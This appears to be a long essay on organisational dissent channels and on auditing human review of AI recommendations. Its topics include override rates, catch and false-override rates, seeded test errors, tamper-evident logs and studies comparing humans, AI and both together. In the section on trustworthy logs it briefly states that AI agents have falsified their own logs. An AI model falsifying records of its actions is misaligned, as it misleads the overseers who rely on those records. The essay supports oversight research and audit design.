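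The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) restricts dissent messages to substantive foreign policy views that staff cannot get across through normal channels. The Policy Planning Staff immediately sends copies to the Secretary of State and a few other senior officials, so nobody in between can dismiss a message as unimportant, although the staff may reject one that doesn't meet the criteria. Employees don't have to show their messages to their supervisors. Retaliating against an author, or revealing the author's identity without authorisation, can lead to dismissal, and appraisals may not criticise an employee for using the channel. But the policy can go ahead before the reply arrives, which may be three months later.

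State Department staff have used the Dissent Channel sparingly, sending an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record 33 in 1977, by Berndt and Holzer's count. They argue that messages have led to reviews and policy adjustments, and have influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Holzer used to oversee the channel, and few outsiders can check the claim because the department does not make the messages public (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*).

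Other assessments are harsher. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2017) concluded that only a handful of Dissent Channel messages had affected policy, and quoted Hannah Gurman's view that the channel let the State Department formally encourage dissent while defusing the threat of public opposition. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels at several agencies by the watchdog group POGO, also found few public success stories. It distinguishes channels that only inform leaders from those that investigate and settle the dispute. The Dissent Channel only informs leaders, perhaps inevitably, because a panel that can investigate a technical question, such as whether an O-ring seals in the cold, can't settle a policy question such as whether the United States should recognise a government.

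The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), a manual page updated in April, still refers staff to the channel "without fear of pressure or penalty". However, Raw Story's *US diplomacy faces 'crisis' as morale plummets under Trump*, summarising a New York Times report, says new employees no longer learn about it in orientation training.

### Someone who means it

All of these procedures depend on a person who disagrees and is willing to say so. If nobody comes forward, an organisation can appoint a devil's advocate. Everyone knows the advocate is doing a job, which avoids retaliation, but the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that it also makes the dissent less effective.

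In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared people who faced a genuine dissenter with people who faced an assigned devil's advocate. The genuine dissenter stimulated more and better solutions, even when the advocate was known to hold the view she had been told to argue. In a related experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of further support for their original view. Listeners may treat an assigned objection as an exercise to get through, and then feel that they have considered the alternatives. These were laboratory discussions, and devil's advocates may still be better than no opposition.

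An AI model asked to argue against a decision is also playing an assigned role. It is inexpensive to use, and it can keep raising objections without the career risk an employee might face. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a language model arguing against another AI system's recommendations can help groups rely on those recommendations more appropriately. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Soohwan Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied 48 people in groups of three senior members and one junior. Counterarguments from an AI model made participants, especially the junior members, more satisfied with both the discussion and its outcome. But the study had only 12 groups, and satisfaction doesn't show that they made better decisions.

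Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts points to the opposite danger. The agent in that trial also argued for an assigned side, chosen by coin flip, but participants didn't know this and usually followed the agent. People may discount an AI objection if they know that someone ordered it, and give it too much weight if they don't. The agency should still tell its deciders when an objection was ordered, because hiding this would deceive them.

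Another weakness of an assigned objection is that it appears in every case. If each benefits officer had to read a two-minute argument against the recommendation in all 150 cases, the reading would take five of their 30 hours and wouldn't help them tell which cases were doubtful. A second AI system that assesses the file without being told to disagree would object only in some cases. Its disagreement would be a reason to look more closely, provided the two systems don't share the same faults. If both treat four months' arrears as one month's pay, they will agree, and the agency will still need an officer who has seen the wage records and is prepared to object.

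### Who should know the objector's name

If the record names the objector, the decision-maker can ask them questions and judge how much they know about the subject. A tribunal may also want to call them later. But a resentful manager could use the record to find out whom to punish.

As a compromise, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving an outside supervisor the whole decision record, including objectors' names, and giving the public a summary without those names. The summary would still name the person who owned the decision and show whether anyone challenged it and what happened afterwards. The researchers want junior employees to be able to say no without being punished, and compare this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop production.

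This protects objectors from publicity, but the people most able to retaliate with a bad appraisal work in the same building. An objection made before the decision will often reach them directly. Even without a name on it, a warning about O-ring resilience from a small team of engineers would have been easy to trace. The supervisor would therefore have to keep objectors' names and also watch how they are treated afterwards. The NRC's 2023 directive offers another partial solution by letting a manager act as a surrogate for the person who submitted an opinion, though the surrogate would need to understand the subject well enough to answer questions.

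AI could also hide who is dissenting. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee et al., 2025) describes a system in which a language model presents a minority member's view to the group without revealing whose it is. If Nemeth's results carry over, this has a drawback, because the group will hear a sincere objection as one more argument from a devil's advocate. The system may still be worth using when the member would otherwise say nothing.

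Too much secrecy can let officials deny that an objection exists. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that ten officers received an award for a Dissent Channel cable opposing the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. One recipient said that the Secretary of State had publicly denied the cable's existence. Such a denial is hard to rebut without breaking the channel's confidentiality rules. Leaks don't help staff who want a confidential hearing. In January 2021, the press published two dissent messages before the staff who wrote them had even submitted them, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *AFSA on Dissent* (2021). Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an organisation classify a record's content but never its existence. An independent body could publish the date and general subject of each objection, which would prevent a denial without identifying anyone.

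### When the choice is already fixed

Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn about real objections that are recorded too late to change the decision. The record still shows that the organisation heard them.

This can happen even when the objection is dated before the signature. Suppose the welfare agency plans to lower its threshold for flagging a discrepancy from £200 a month to £100. On Monday, a director orders the new suspension letters and tells the minister's office that the change is coming. On Wednesday, the director invites objections, and an analyst writes that people with irregular shifts often report earnings that differ from their employers' records by more than £100 in a single month. On Friday, the director replies that officers will take this into account, and signs. The director had already made the choice on Monday, before inviting objections.

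To prevent this, the agency should ask for objections before it spends money on a change or announces it. It should record the date it first did either, next to the dates of the objection and the answer. The software can keep the old threshold until the director has answered in writing. If the director doesn't reply within, say, five working days, the objection should go to the next manager while the old threshold stays in place. An urgent correction that protects claimants could take effect before the review, but the record should then show that order.

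The reply in this example would also fail the NRC's standard, because an independent reader couldn't tell from it why £100 was still the right figure. In a better reply, the director might explain that the agency had tested the new threshold on last year's claims, and give the share of flagged claimants who turned out to have irregular shifts. If the director had never run that test, having to write the reply would make the omission obvious.

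Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more revealing than the number of decisions stopped. The cover sheet on the NRC's forms already records something similar: whether the employee ended up agreeing, accepted some changes but still objected, or continued to object. A low count could mean that the original decisions were good, and managers could inflate the count by changing a few words, so someone would have to read a sample of the changed decisions. But if staff had raised forty objections to new thresholds over three years and the agency had never altered a threshold, the next analyst would have little reason to object.

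## Auditing the checkpoint

An agency can hold a complete record for every case, with reasons, alternatives and answers to objections, while its officers approve whatever the software proposes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) states that declaring that human oversight exists does not prove that it does. Someone outside the team has to check whether officers are exercising oversight. The easiest figure to ask for is the override rate, the share of cases in which the final decision differed from the AI's recommendation, but it reveals very little about whether anyone examined the cases.

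### Two officers with the same override rate

Suppose two benefits officers each decide 1,000 cases, and the system's recommendation is wrong in 50 of each officer's cases. Each officer overrides 35 recommendations. One reads the files and overrides only when the evidence contradicts the recommendation. The other has heard that auditors distrust officers who never disagree, and rejects 35 recommendations at random.

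| | Attentive officer (best case) | Random officer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Wrong recommendations the officer overrode | 35 of 50 | About 2 of 50 |
| Correct recommendations the officer overrode | 0 of 950 | About 33 of 950 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 15 | About 81 |

The last row assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation makes the decision correct and overriding a correct one makes it wrong. The random officer then makes more wrong decisions than the software alone, which would have made 50. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example. If an AI system is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their final accuracy could be anything from 33% to 100%.

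Two other rates do distinguish the officers:

- catch rate = wrong recommendations overridden ÷ all wrong recommendations;
- false override rate = correct recommendations overridden ÷ all correct recommendations.

An officer who overrides at random has, on average, the same catch rate and false override rate, here 3.5%. The attentive officer has a catch rate of 70% and a false override rate of zero. An auditor should look at the gap between the two rates rather than the catch rate alone, because an officer who distrusts everything will also have a high catch rate.

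Finding no overrides at all is more informative, at least over a long period. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, whatever is written in the process document. But an officer who decides 30 cases a day and overrides 3.5% of them will have no overrides on about one day in three, so a single day without one is unremarkable. Over a 150-case week, the chance falls to about one in 200, and a month without any overrides needs an explanation.

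Managers shouldn't set a target for overrides, because the quickest way for reviewers to meet it is to reject outputs at random. According to Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who both routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. A reviewer who nearly always agrees with an accurate system may be doing the job well, but there should be other evidence of it.

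### Good and bad changes of mind

A catch rate doesn't show whether the officer missed the error alone or saw it and then gave in to the software. If the agency records first judgements, an auditor can find out. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios for this:

- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person started wrong, received correct advice and ended right ÷ all cases where the person started wrong and received correct advice;
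- relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person started right, received wrong advice and stayed right ÷ all cases where the person started right and received wrong advice.

Suppose an officer's first judgement was wrong in 40 cases where the system was right, and the officer corrected 34 of them. RAIR is 34/40, or 85%. In another 25 cases, the officer was right and the system wrong, and the officer kept the right answer in 10. RSR is 10/25, or 40%. The system's advice led the officer to correct 34 wrong judgements and abandon 15 right ones. A manager who looks only at accuracy will see a net gain of 19 correct decisions, but not the 15 claimants who received a wrong decision after the officer had first reached the right one.

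*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) compares these ratios with an older measure, the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. If the officer adopted the system's answer in all 15 spoiled cases, the switch fraction is 49 out of 65, or 75%. It would still be 75% if all 49 switches had been mistakes.

If a case has only two possible outcomes, the RAIR and RSR of someone who switches regardless of who is right will add up to 100% on average. For example, someone who switches this way in 75% of disagreements will have an average RAIR of 75% and an average RSR of 25%. The officer's ratios add up to 125%, so the officer has some ability to tell good advice from bad, though not much.

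This check casts doubt on one of Schemmer and colleagues' own conclusions. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong for half of the reviews. Participants who saw no explanations had a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of 72%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two ratios add up to just over 100%, so people who kept their first answer about 70% of the time, whether or not the advice was right, would have scored nearly the same. Participants who saw explanations did slightly better, with a RAIR of 39% and an RSR of 69%.

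The ratios also leave out every case in which the officer and the system agreed from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists the eight possible combinations of right and wrong first judgements, advice and final decisions, and the ratios cover only four. If an officer reads the arrears payment as one month's wages, just as the software did, the claimant loses their benefits and neither ratio changes. There is also little to compare an officer's scores with, because 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in the paper tested lay people or crowd workers.

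The greatest practical difficulty is that the auditor can't calculate either ratio, or the catch rate, without knowing the right answer. An experimenter knows it in advance, but the agency usually finds out only if a payslip arrives or an appeal succeeds. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that people may not appeal if they fear the consequences or don't know the procedure, so counting appeals is a poor substitute. The auditor therefore has to create some cases with a known answer, or establish the answer afterwards.

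### Guns that aren't there

A seeded error is a case that an auditor inserts, with an AI recommendation known to be wrong, to test whether deciders catch it. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked this way. Airports have used a similar test, called threat image projection, for more than 25 years. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices it.

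People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and most security officers will never see a real bomb. Besides testing officers, the false images make threats less rare, and immediate feedback gives officers a reason to keep looking.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked whether the resulting scores reflect how well officers detect real prohibited items. They analysed almost 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 security officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers with higher scores were more likely to pass the covert tests, and an increase of one standard deviation in the score raised the odds of passing by nearly half.

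The scores overstated how well officers detected real items, however. Officers found 79% of the real items but a larger share of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research at another airport in which officers judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, either because officers improved or because they had come to recognise the images. If an agency reuses the same twenty seeded errors, its reviewers will come to recognise them within months.

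For the benefits agency, an auditor could take closed claims with a well-established outcome, change the identifying details and attach a wrong recommendation. Some should contain the arrears error, and others someone else's wage record or a rule the software misapplied. A few should wrongly recommend that payments continue, because otherwise officers could pass by doubting every recommended suspension. The auditor also needs disguised cases with correct recommendations, to measure the false override rate.

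Suppose the officers catch 42 of 60 seeded errors, or 70%. Chance affects any sample, and the 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from roughly 57% to 80%. The standard calculation, called the Wilson interval, is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.7, *n* is 60 and *z* is 1.96. The earlier example of when to stop a case assumed that reviewers catch half of the errors. If the interval replaces that assumption and the other figures stay the same, a review prevents £6.84 of harm at the bottom of the interval and £9.60 at the top. Both are more than the £5 a review costs, so the estimate is precise enough to show that the agency should keep reviewing these cases. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, also treats the success rate of human review as a measured quantity or a stated assumption.

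Sixty cases are far too few to judge individuals. Each of the five officers would see 12, and for one who caught 8, the confidence interval would run from 39% to 86%. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per airport officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before scores have consequences, which required an average of 214 images per officer in half a year. If seeded errors made up 3% of a benefits officer's 30 daily cases, and benefits officers varied as much as airport staff, reaching 214 would take about a year.

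*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends testing reviewers periodically without the machine's help. Comparing the results can help explain a low catch rate. If reviewers catch 90% of errors when they work alone and 70% when they see the machine's recommendation, the recommendation is probably misleading them. If they catch 70% either way, they may need training or better information.

### Keeping tests away from real claimants

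Airports test their staff on real bags, so they have to make sure the test doesn't replace the real inspection. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes an early American version in which the conveyor belt stopped if the officer missed the false item. A message then notified the officer of the mistake and gave instructions to search the bag. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, an officer who spotted a false item had to examine the image again without it.

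Attaching a false recommendation to a live benefits claim would be riskier. Even if the software revealed the test immediately, the officer might have trouble forgetting the wrong answer, and the claimant would wait longer. Fictitious claims based on closed files avoid this, but the agency still needs several safeguards:

- The software blocks every effect of a seeded case, including payments, letters and messages to other agencies. The auditor holds the list of seeded cases and checks it against the payment system every day.
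- Officers know that the agency uses seeded errors but not which cases contain them. They get the result after they have signed.
- The agency counts the tests as casework. Sixty tests at 12 minutes each take 12 hours, and real claimants shouldn't wait longer because of them.
- The agency excludes seeded cases from its statistics and from any data used to retrain the software, which could otherwise learn the auditor's deliberate mistakes.

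The ICO's audit toolkit is less demanding. ICO's *Human review* suggests testing the process on a sample of decisions, but lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information only as an option to consider. Making such tests optional seems reasonable for minor decisions. But where a wrong approval could lead to someone losing their home, an agency that has never tested its reviewers has little basis for claiming that they would notice the error.

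### Time, and a second officer

The time between opening a case and signing the decision is easier to collect, but an average can hide rushed reviews. An officer who spends 27 minutes on 40% of cases and two minutes on the rest averages 12 minutes, the time the agency allows, but the median is two minutes. An auditor should compare the median with the time a competent officer needs for that kind of case, then read some of the cases with the shortest times, since two minutes may be enough to review a duplicate claim but not a year of wage records.

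A review can be long without being careful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident, but they missed defects that produced no visible failure because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed those defects. Asking officers how thoroughly they reviewed their cases therefore can't replace testing the officers.

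An auditor can get evidence about real cases through blind re-decision. A second officer decides each case again from the file as it stood on the day of the original decision, without seeing the recommendation, the risk score or the first officer's decision. Suppose the auditor does this with 200 suspensions that the system recommended and an officer approved, and the second officer reaches a different outcome in 36 of them (18%).

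Some of the 18% may reflect ordinary disagreement, since officers differ on difficult cases even without software. To measure this, the auditor also needs two officers to decide the same files independently, without a recommendation. If they differ in 10% of cases, about 20 of the 36 disagreements are ordinary variation. The other 16 or so suggest that the recommendation changed decisions, though it may have changed some for the better. A panel that doesn't know who reached which answer should settle all 36. If it sides with the second officer in 24, the agency has 24 suspensions to reverse, and the auditor can use the panel's answers to calculate the reliance ratios.

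The 200 files alone take 40 hours to audit, more than a full day's work for all five officers. The sample should consist mostly of agreements, since these include the errors that nobody caught. Darapaneni and colleagues also recommend sampling agreements to check for rubber-stamping. Even the attentive officer in the first example missed 15 wrong recommendations in 965 agreements, or about 1.6%. An auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen agreements and finds nothing wrong can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 3%.

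### Reviewers in real organisations

Regulators have begun to look at human review in practice, but they have mostly described it rather than measured how often reviewers catch errors. Among the most useful descriptions is the ICO's 2026 work on recruitment, which gives the example of a manager who "rubber-stamped" the rejection of every candidate a tool had marked red, while some of those marked amber might get a review. The ICO also found that, even within one application process, a hiring manager may weigh a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but reject another candidate with a click because of a low score.

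Auditors should sample rejections separately, because those are the decisions that harm people and that managers have least reason to revisit. If auditors look only at the people an employer hired, they will find careful human decisions. The average review time across all candidates could also look acceptable if managers spend half an hour on each finalist.

In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, issued a checklist for assessing human oversight of automated decisions. EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high. According to DLA Piper, the checklist covers logs, performance indicators, appeals, root-cause analysis after failures and the operator's authority to override or suspend a system. Institutions assess themselves, so one could have an indicator for every item and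 still not know how many wrong recommendations its staff approve.

Airport security in the United States shows why self-assessment is risky. *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), examined tests run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The TSA had hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that its local staff carried out at 40 airports. Security officers performed worse in the contractor's tests, which suggests that the local results overstated their performance. One likely reason is that officers recognised the local testers. Local managers had trouble finding unfamiliar people to play passengers, and some used new recruits or staff from other government agencies.

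A team leader who writes seeded errors for their own team will face a similar problem. Officers may recognise the leader's style, and the leader will look better if the officers do well. Someone from another office should write the cases and keep the list.

### A log that an auditor can trust

The software that displays the file, records the signature and stops the payment should write the log as each event happens. An AI agent shouldn't write it, because agents have falsified their own logs. In the arrears case, the log must show both what the system recommended and whether the payment stopped.

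The log should also make later changes obvious. A common method is a hash chain. A hash function, *H*, turns any text into a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The code for each entry covers both the entry and the previous code:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If a manager later changes the time Hale signed, the code for that entry no longer matches, and correcting the code would break the link to the next entry. But a manager with full control of the system could recalculate the whole chain. To guard against this, the agency can send the latest code every evening to a body it doesn't control, such as an external audit office.

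A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. The auditor should therefore compare the log with the payment system to find suspensions without a signature. Even a well-funded programme can have serious gaps in its data. GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports reported no threat image projection results in fiscal year 2013. Some new X-ray machines had the feature switched off because of software problems, and staff had to upload results from older ones by hand. The TSA had no process for checking that every airport had reported.

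Statutory logging duties set a minimum for some systems, but the agency should keep decision records at least until the deadlines for appeals and audits have passed. A claimant should be able to get the record of their own case, including the recommendation, the reasons and any change from the first judgement. They don't need the officer's scores on seeded errors or the details of other people's claims.

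*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) uses audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability but creates privacy risks. To protect officers' privacy, the agency can delete records of how long each page was open sooner than the decision record, and give managers team figures rather than individual ones. Officers should be able to see and challenge their own results. The auditor should release an individual's score only when there are enough cases to support a conclusion.

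### What an auditor can order

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They separate the people who correct individual outputs in real time from those who can redesign or retrain the system, and from compliance staff who enforce legal and contractual duties. An audit often uncovers problems that the benefits officer has no power to fix, so its findings have to reach the people who can. The agency might agree on these responses in advance:

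| Finding | Who must act | What the auditor can order |
|---|---|---|
| Officers catch far more errors without the recommendation | The head of claims | Hide the recommendation until officers have recorded a first judgement |
| The median review is much shorter than the work requires | The manager who sets the caseload | Fewer cases per officer |
| One officer's catch rate is low across enough cases | The officer's manager | Training, and different work until the officer passes a new test |
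| Blind re-decision finds wrong suspensions | The head of claims | Restore the payments and review similar cases |
| Suspensions have no signed record | The owner of the software | No further suspensions through that route until it is fixed |

Airports already have rules like the one for individual officers. EU rules require more training for screeners whose scores on projected images fall below a threshold, and American officers who fail a covert test must complete remedial training before returning to screening. But it would be unfair only to retrain an officer who failed because of the caseload or the screen design.

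Rubber-stamping can also change the legal status of past decisions. As the ICO pointed out in 2019, such decisions may count as solely automated, so claimants could be entitled to safeguards the agency thought it didn't owe them. The auditor should therefore be able to report a finding of rubber-stamping to the regulator without the agency's permission.

An order achieves little if nobody checks whether the agency carried it out. The TSA produced a report with recommendations after every six-month cycle of covert tests, but local directors didn't have to follow them and headquarters didn't track whether they did. After GAO criticised this, the TSA introduced a standard format for corrective action plans and planned to reassess airports 30 to 60 days after receiving their plans.

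The benefits agency should likewise run new seeded errors after each change, enough to detect an improvement. If officers caught 42 of 60 before the change and 48 of 60 after, the difference could easily be chance. To have a good chance of confirming a rise from 70% to 80%, the auditor would need about 300 seeded errors in each round, or more than three months of testing at the agency's current rate. Until then, the auditor should keep the other orders in force and have a second officer check every suspension that could cause a claimant to lose their home.

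## Whether a human decision makes the outcome better or worse

Even if an audit shows that officers catch 70% of the software's errors, the agency might get better results without them, because officers also reject some correct recommendations. Whether they improve accuracy depends on the software's error rate *e*, their catch rate *c* and their false override rate *f*. If overriding a wrong recommendation always makes the decision right, officers help only when

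*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the share of all cases that officers correct, and the right side is the share they make worse. If the software is wrong in 3% of cases and officers catch 70% of its errors, they do more good than harm only if they reject fewer than about 2.2% of its correct recommendations. At the same catch rate, the limit falls to about 0.7% for software that is wrong in 1% of cases and about 0.07% for software that is wrong in 0.1%. An officer who improved decisions last year may therefore make them worse this year because the software has improved.

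The main objection to decision checkpoints is that a human decision can make the outcome worse. Where AI is more accurate than people, requiring a person to decide adds errors. It also adds delay, and two officers may decide identical claims differently.

Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and former White House adviser, and three co-authors applied the argument to medicine in a JAMA essay of August 2026. In the text published by Khosla Ventures, they argue that AI alone will soon outperform both physicians and physicians with AI at five cognitive tasks, such as managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose skills. According to Medical Economics, they wrote that keeping humans in the loop to correct AI errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI ...". Two of the four, Vinod and Neal Khosla, have business interests in health AI, but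 experiments can test the prediction.

### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

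The average combines opposite effects, depending on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance (*g* = −0.54). When the person was better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). One of the experiments produced both results with the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. In classifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

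Most of those systems predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI again did worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). The two analyses found similar results even though they share almost no studies. But relatively few experiments tested the AI alone, and these may differ from the rest. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work.

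Neither analysis shows that every combination of people and AI performs worse. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input, as happens at many checkpoints. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain this.

### Doctors and newer models

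Medicine offers some of the clearest recent comparisons, because test cases usually have a known answer. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose complex cases with or without suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then revise their answers after seeing an AI system's answer and sources. The table also includes *From Tool to Teammate*, with figures that Bentegeac and colleagues cite.

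| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% and 85%, in two workflows | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the system was right in 644 of 736 decisions. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the system was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. As a checkpoint on the system, they would have corrected a wrong answer in 4.2% of all decisions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 9.1%.

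The kidney specialists erred mostly by rejecting good advice. Participants in the AI group answered first and then saw GPT-5's suggestion. Of the 178 responses in which they were initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected only 85. Only one of their 69 initially correct responses became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Warning these doctors about automation bias could well have made their decisions worse.

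Human decisions don't necessarily prevent the worst mistakes. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared diagnostic work-ups and treatment plans for 150 primary-care cases. Evaluators rated 20.7% of the physicians' responses poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% for Anthropic's Opus model. Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026).

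In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), however, people working with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did better than GPT-4o alone. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, the review found that language models beat humans in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often when tasks were more realistic and clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies tested models that are now out of date, but realism still matters because a written case contains selected facts about a single diagnosis, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to find out which facts matter. Microsoft's study also used simulations rather than real consultations (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*,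 2026).

The objection is largely right for well-defined questions with a known answer, so a checkpoint there needs a justification other than average accuracy. The objection is much less certain to hold for a benefits agency, whose software may be far worse than GPT-5 and whose files may leave out the decisive fact.

### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, criticises human oversight for almost the opposite reason to Emanuel and his co-authors, who think AI is becoming too good for people to correct. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he argues that many government systems are too flawed to use, and that promising human oversight makes them look acceptable.

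Green surveyed 41 documents, including 23 laws and bills, that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He found that they assume people can provide this oversight, although most research suggested that they can't do so reliably. He concludes that the policies give the public "a false sense of security" and move the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. This shift of blame is a policy-level form of Elish's moral crumple zone.

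Police in Detroit arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced an incorrect match. The system's vendors blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to introduce the system.

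Green finds a similar evasion in *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. A score that never changes a sentence is useless. If the score does change sentences, the court needed to know whether it was good enough to do so, which the court could not learn from the fact that judges have discretion.

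Green probably underestimates what people can do. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians ended with the right answer in a third of the cases where the AI was wrong, so their oversight was unreliable but had some value. Green's argument about legitimacy still holds, because it would apply even to perfect overseers. If an agency has no right to monitor a group of people, officers who correct every mistaken match only make the monitoring more efficient.

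In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) define humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, as using phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible downsides. They suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence supports it. If the human has no evident effect, they consider the phrase likely to be humanwashing. An agency could answer these questions with its catch rate and false override rate.

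The losses in the 2024 meta-analysis were relative to the AI alone. Compared with working unaided, people gained more from AI when the AI alone performed better than they did alone. These results don't support Wilson and colleagues' further conclusion that better models may lead to poorer outcomes.

### Evidence before the system starts

Green wants agencies to justify a system in two stages before they use it. He doesn't propose letting algorithms run by themselves.

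In the first stage, the agency explains in writing why the algorithm is appropriate. It must rule out uses that would violate basic rights however accurate the system is. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
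| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first with members of the public, which is quick and carries little risk, and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The agency must also plan how to monitor the staff afterwards, because their behaviour can change.

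In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject the system. Green bases this on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The welfare agency could test a checkpoint in this way before launch by giving officers closed claims with seeded errors. If they caught 40% of the errors and rejected 5% of the correct recommendations, the checkpoint would lower accuracy unless the software was wrong in more than about 11% of cases. The agency could then redesign the screen, limit the checkpoint to certain cases or abandon the software.

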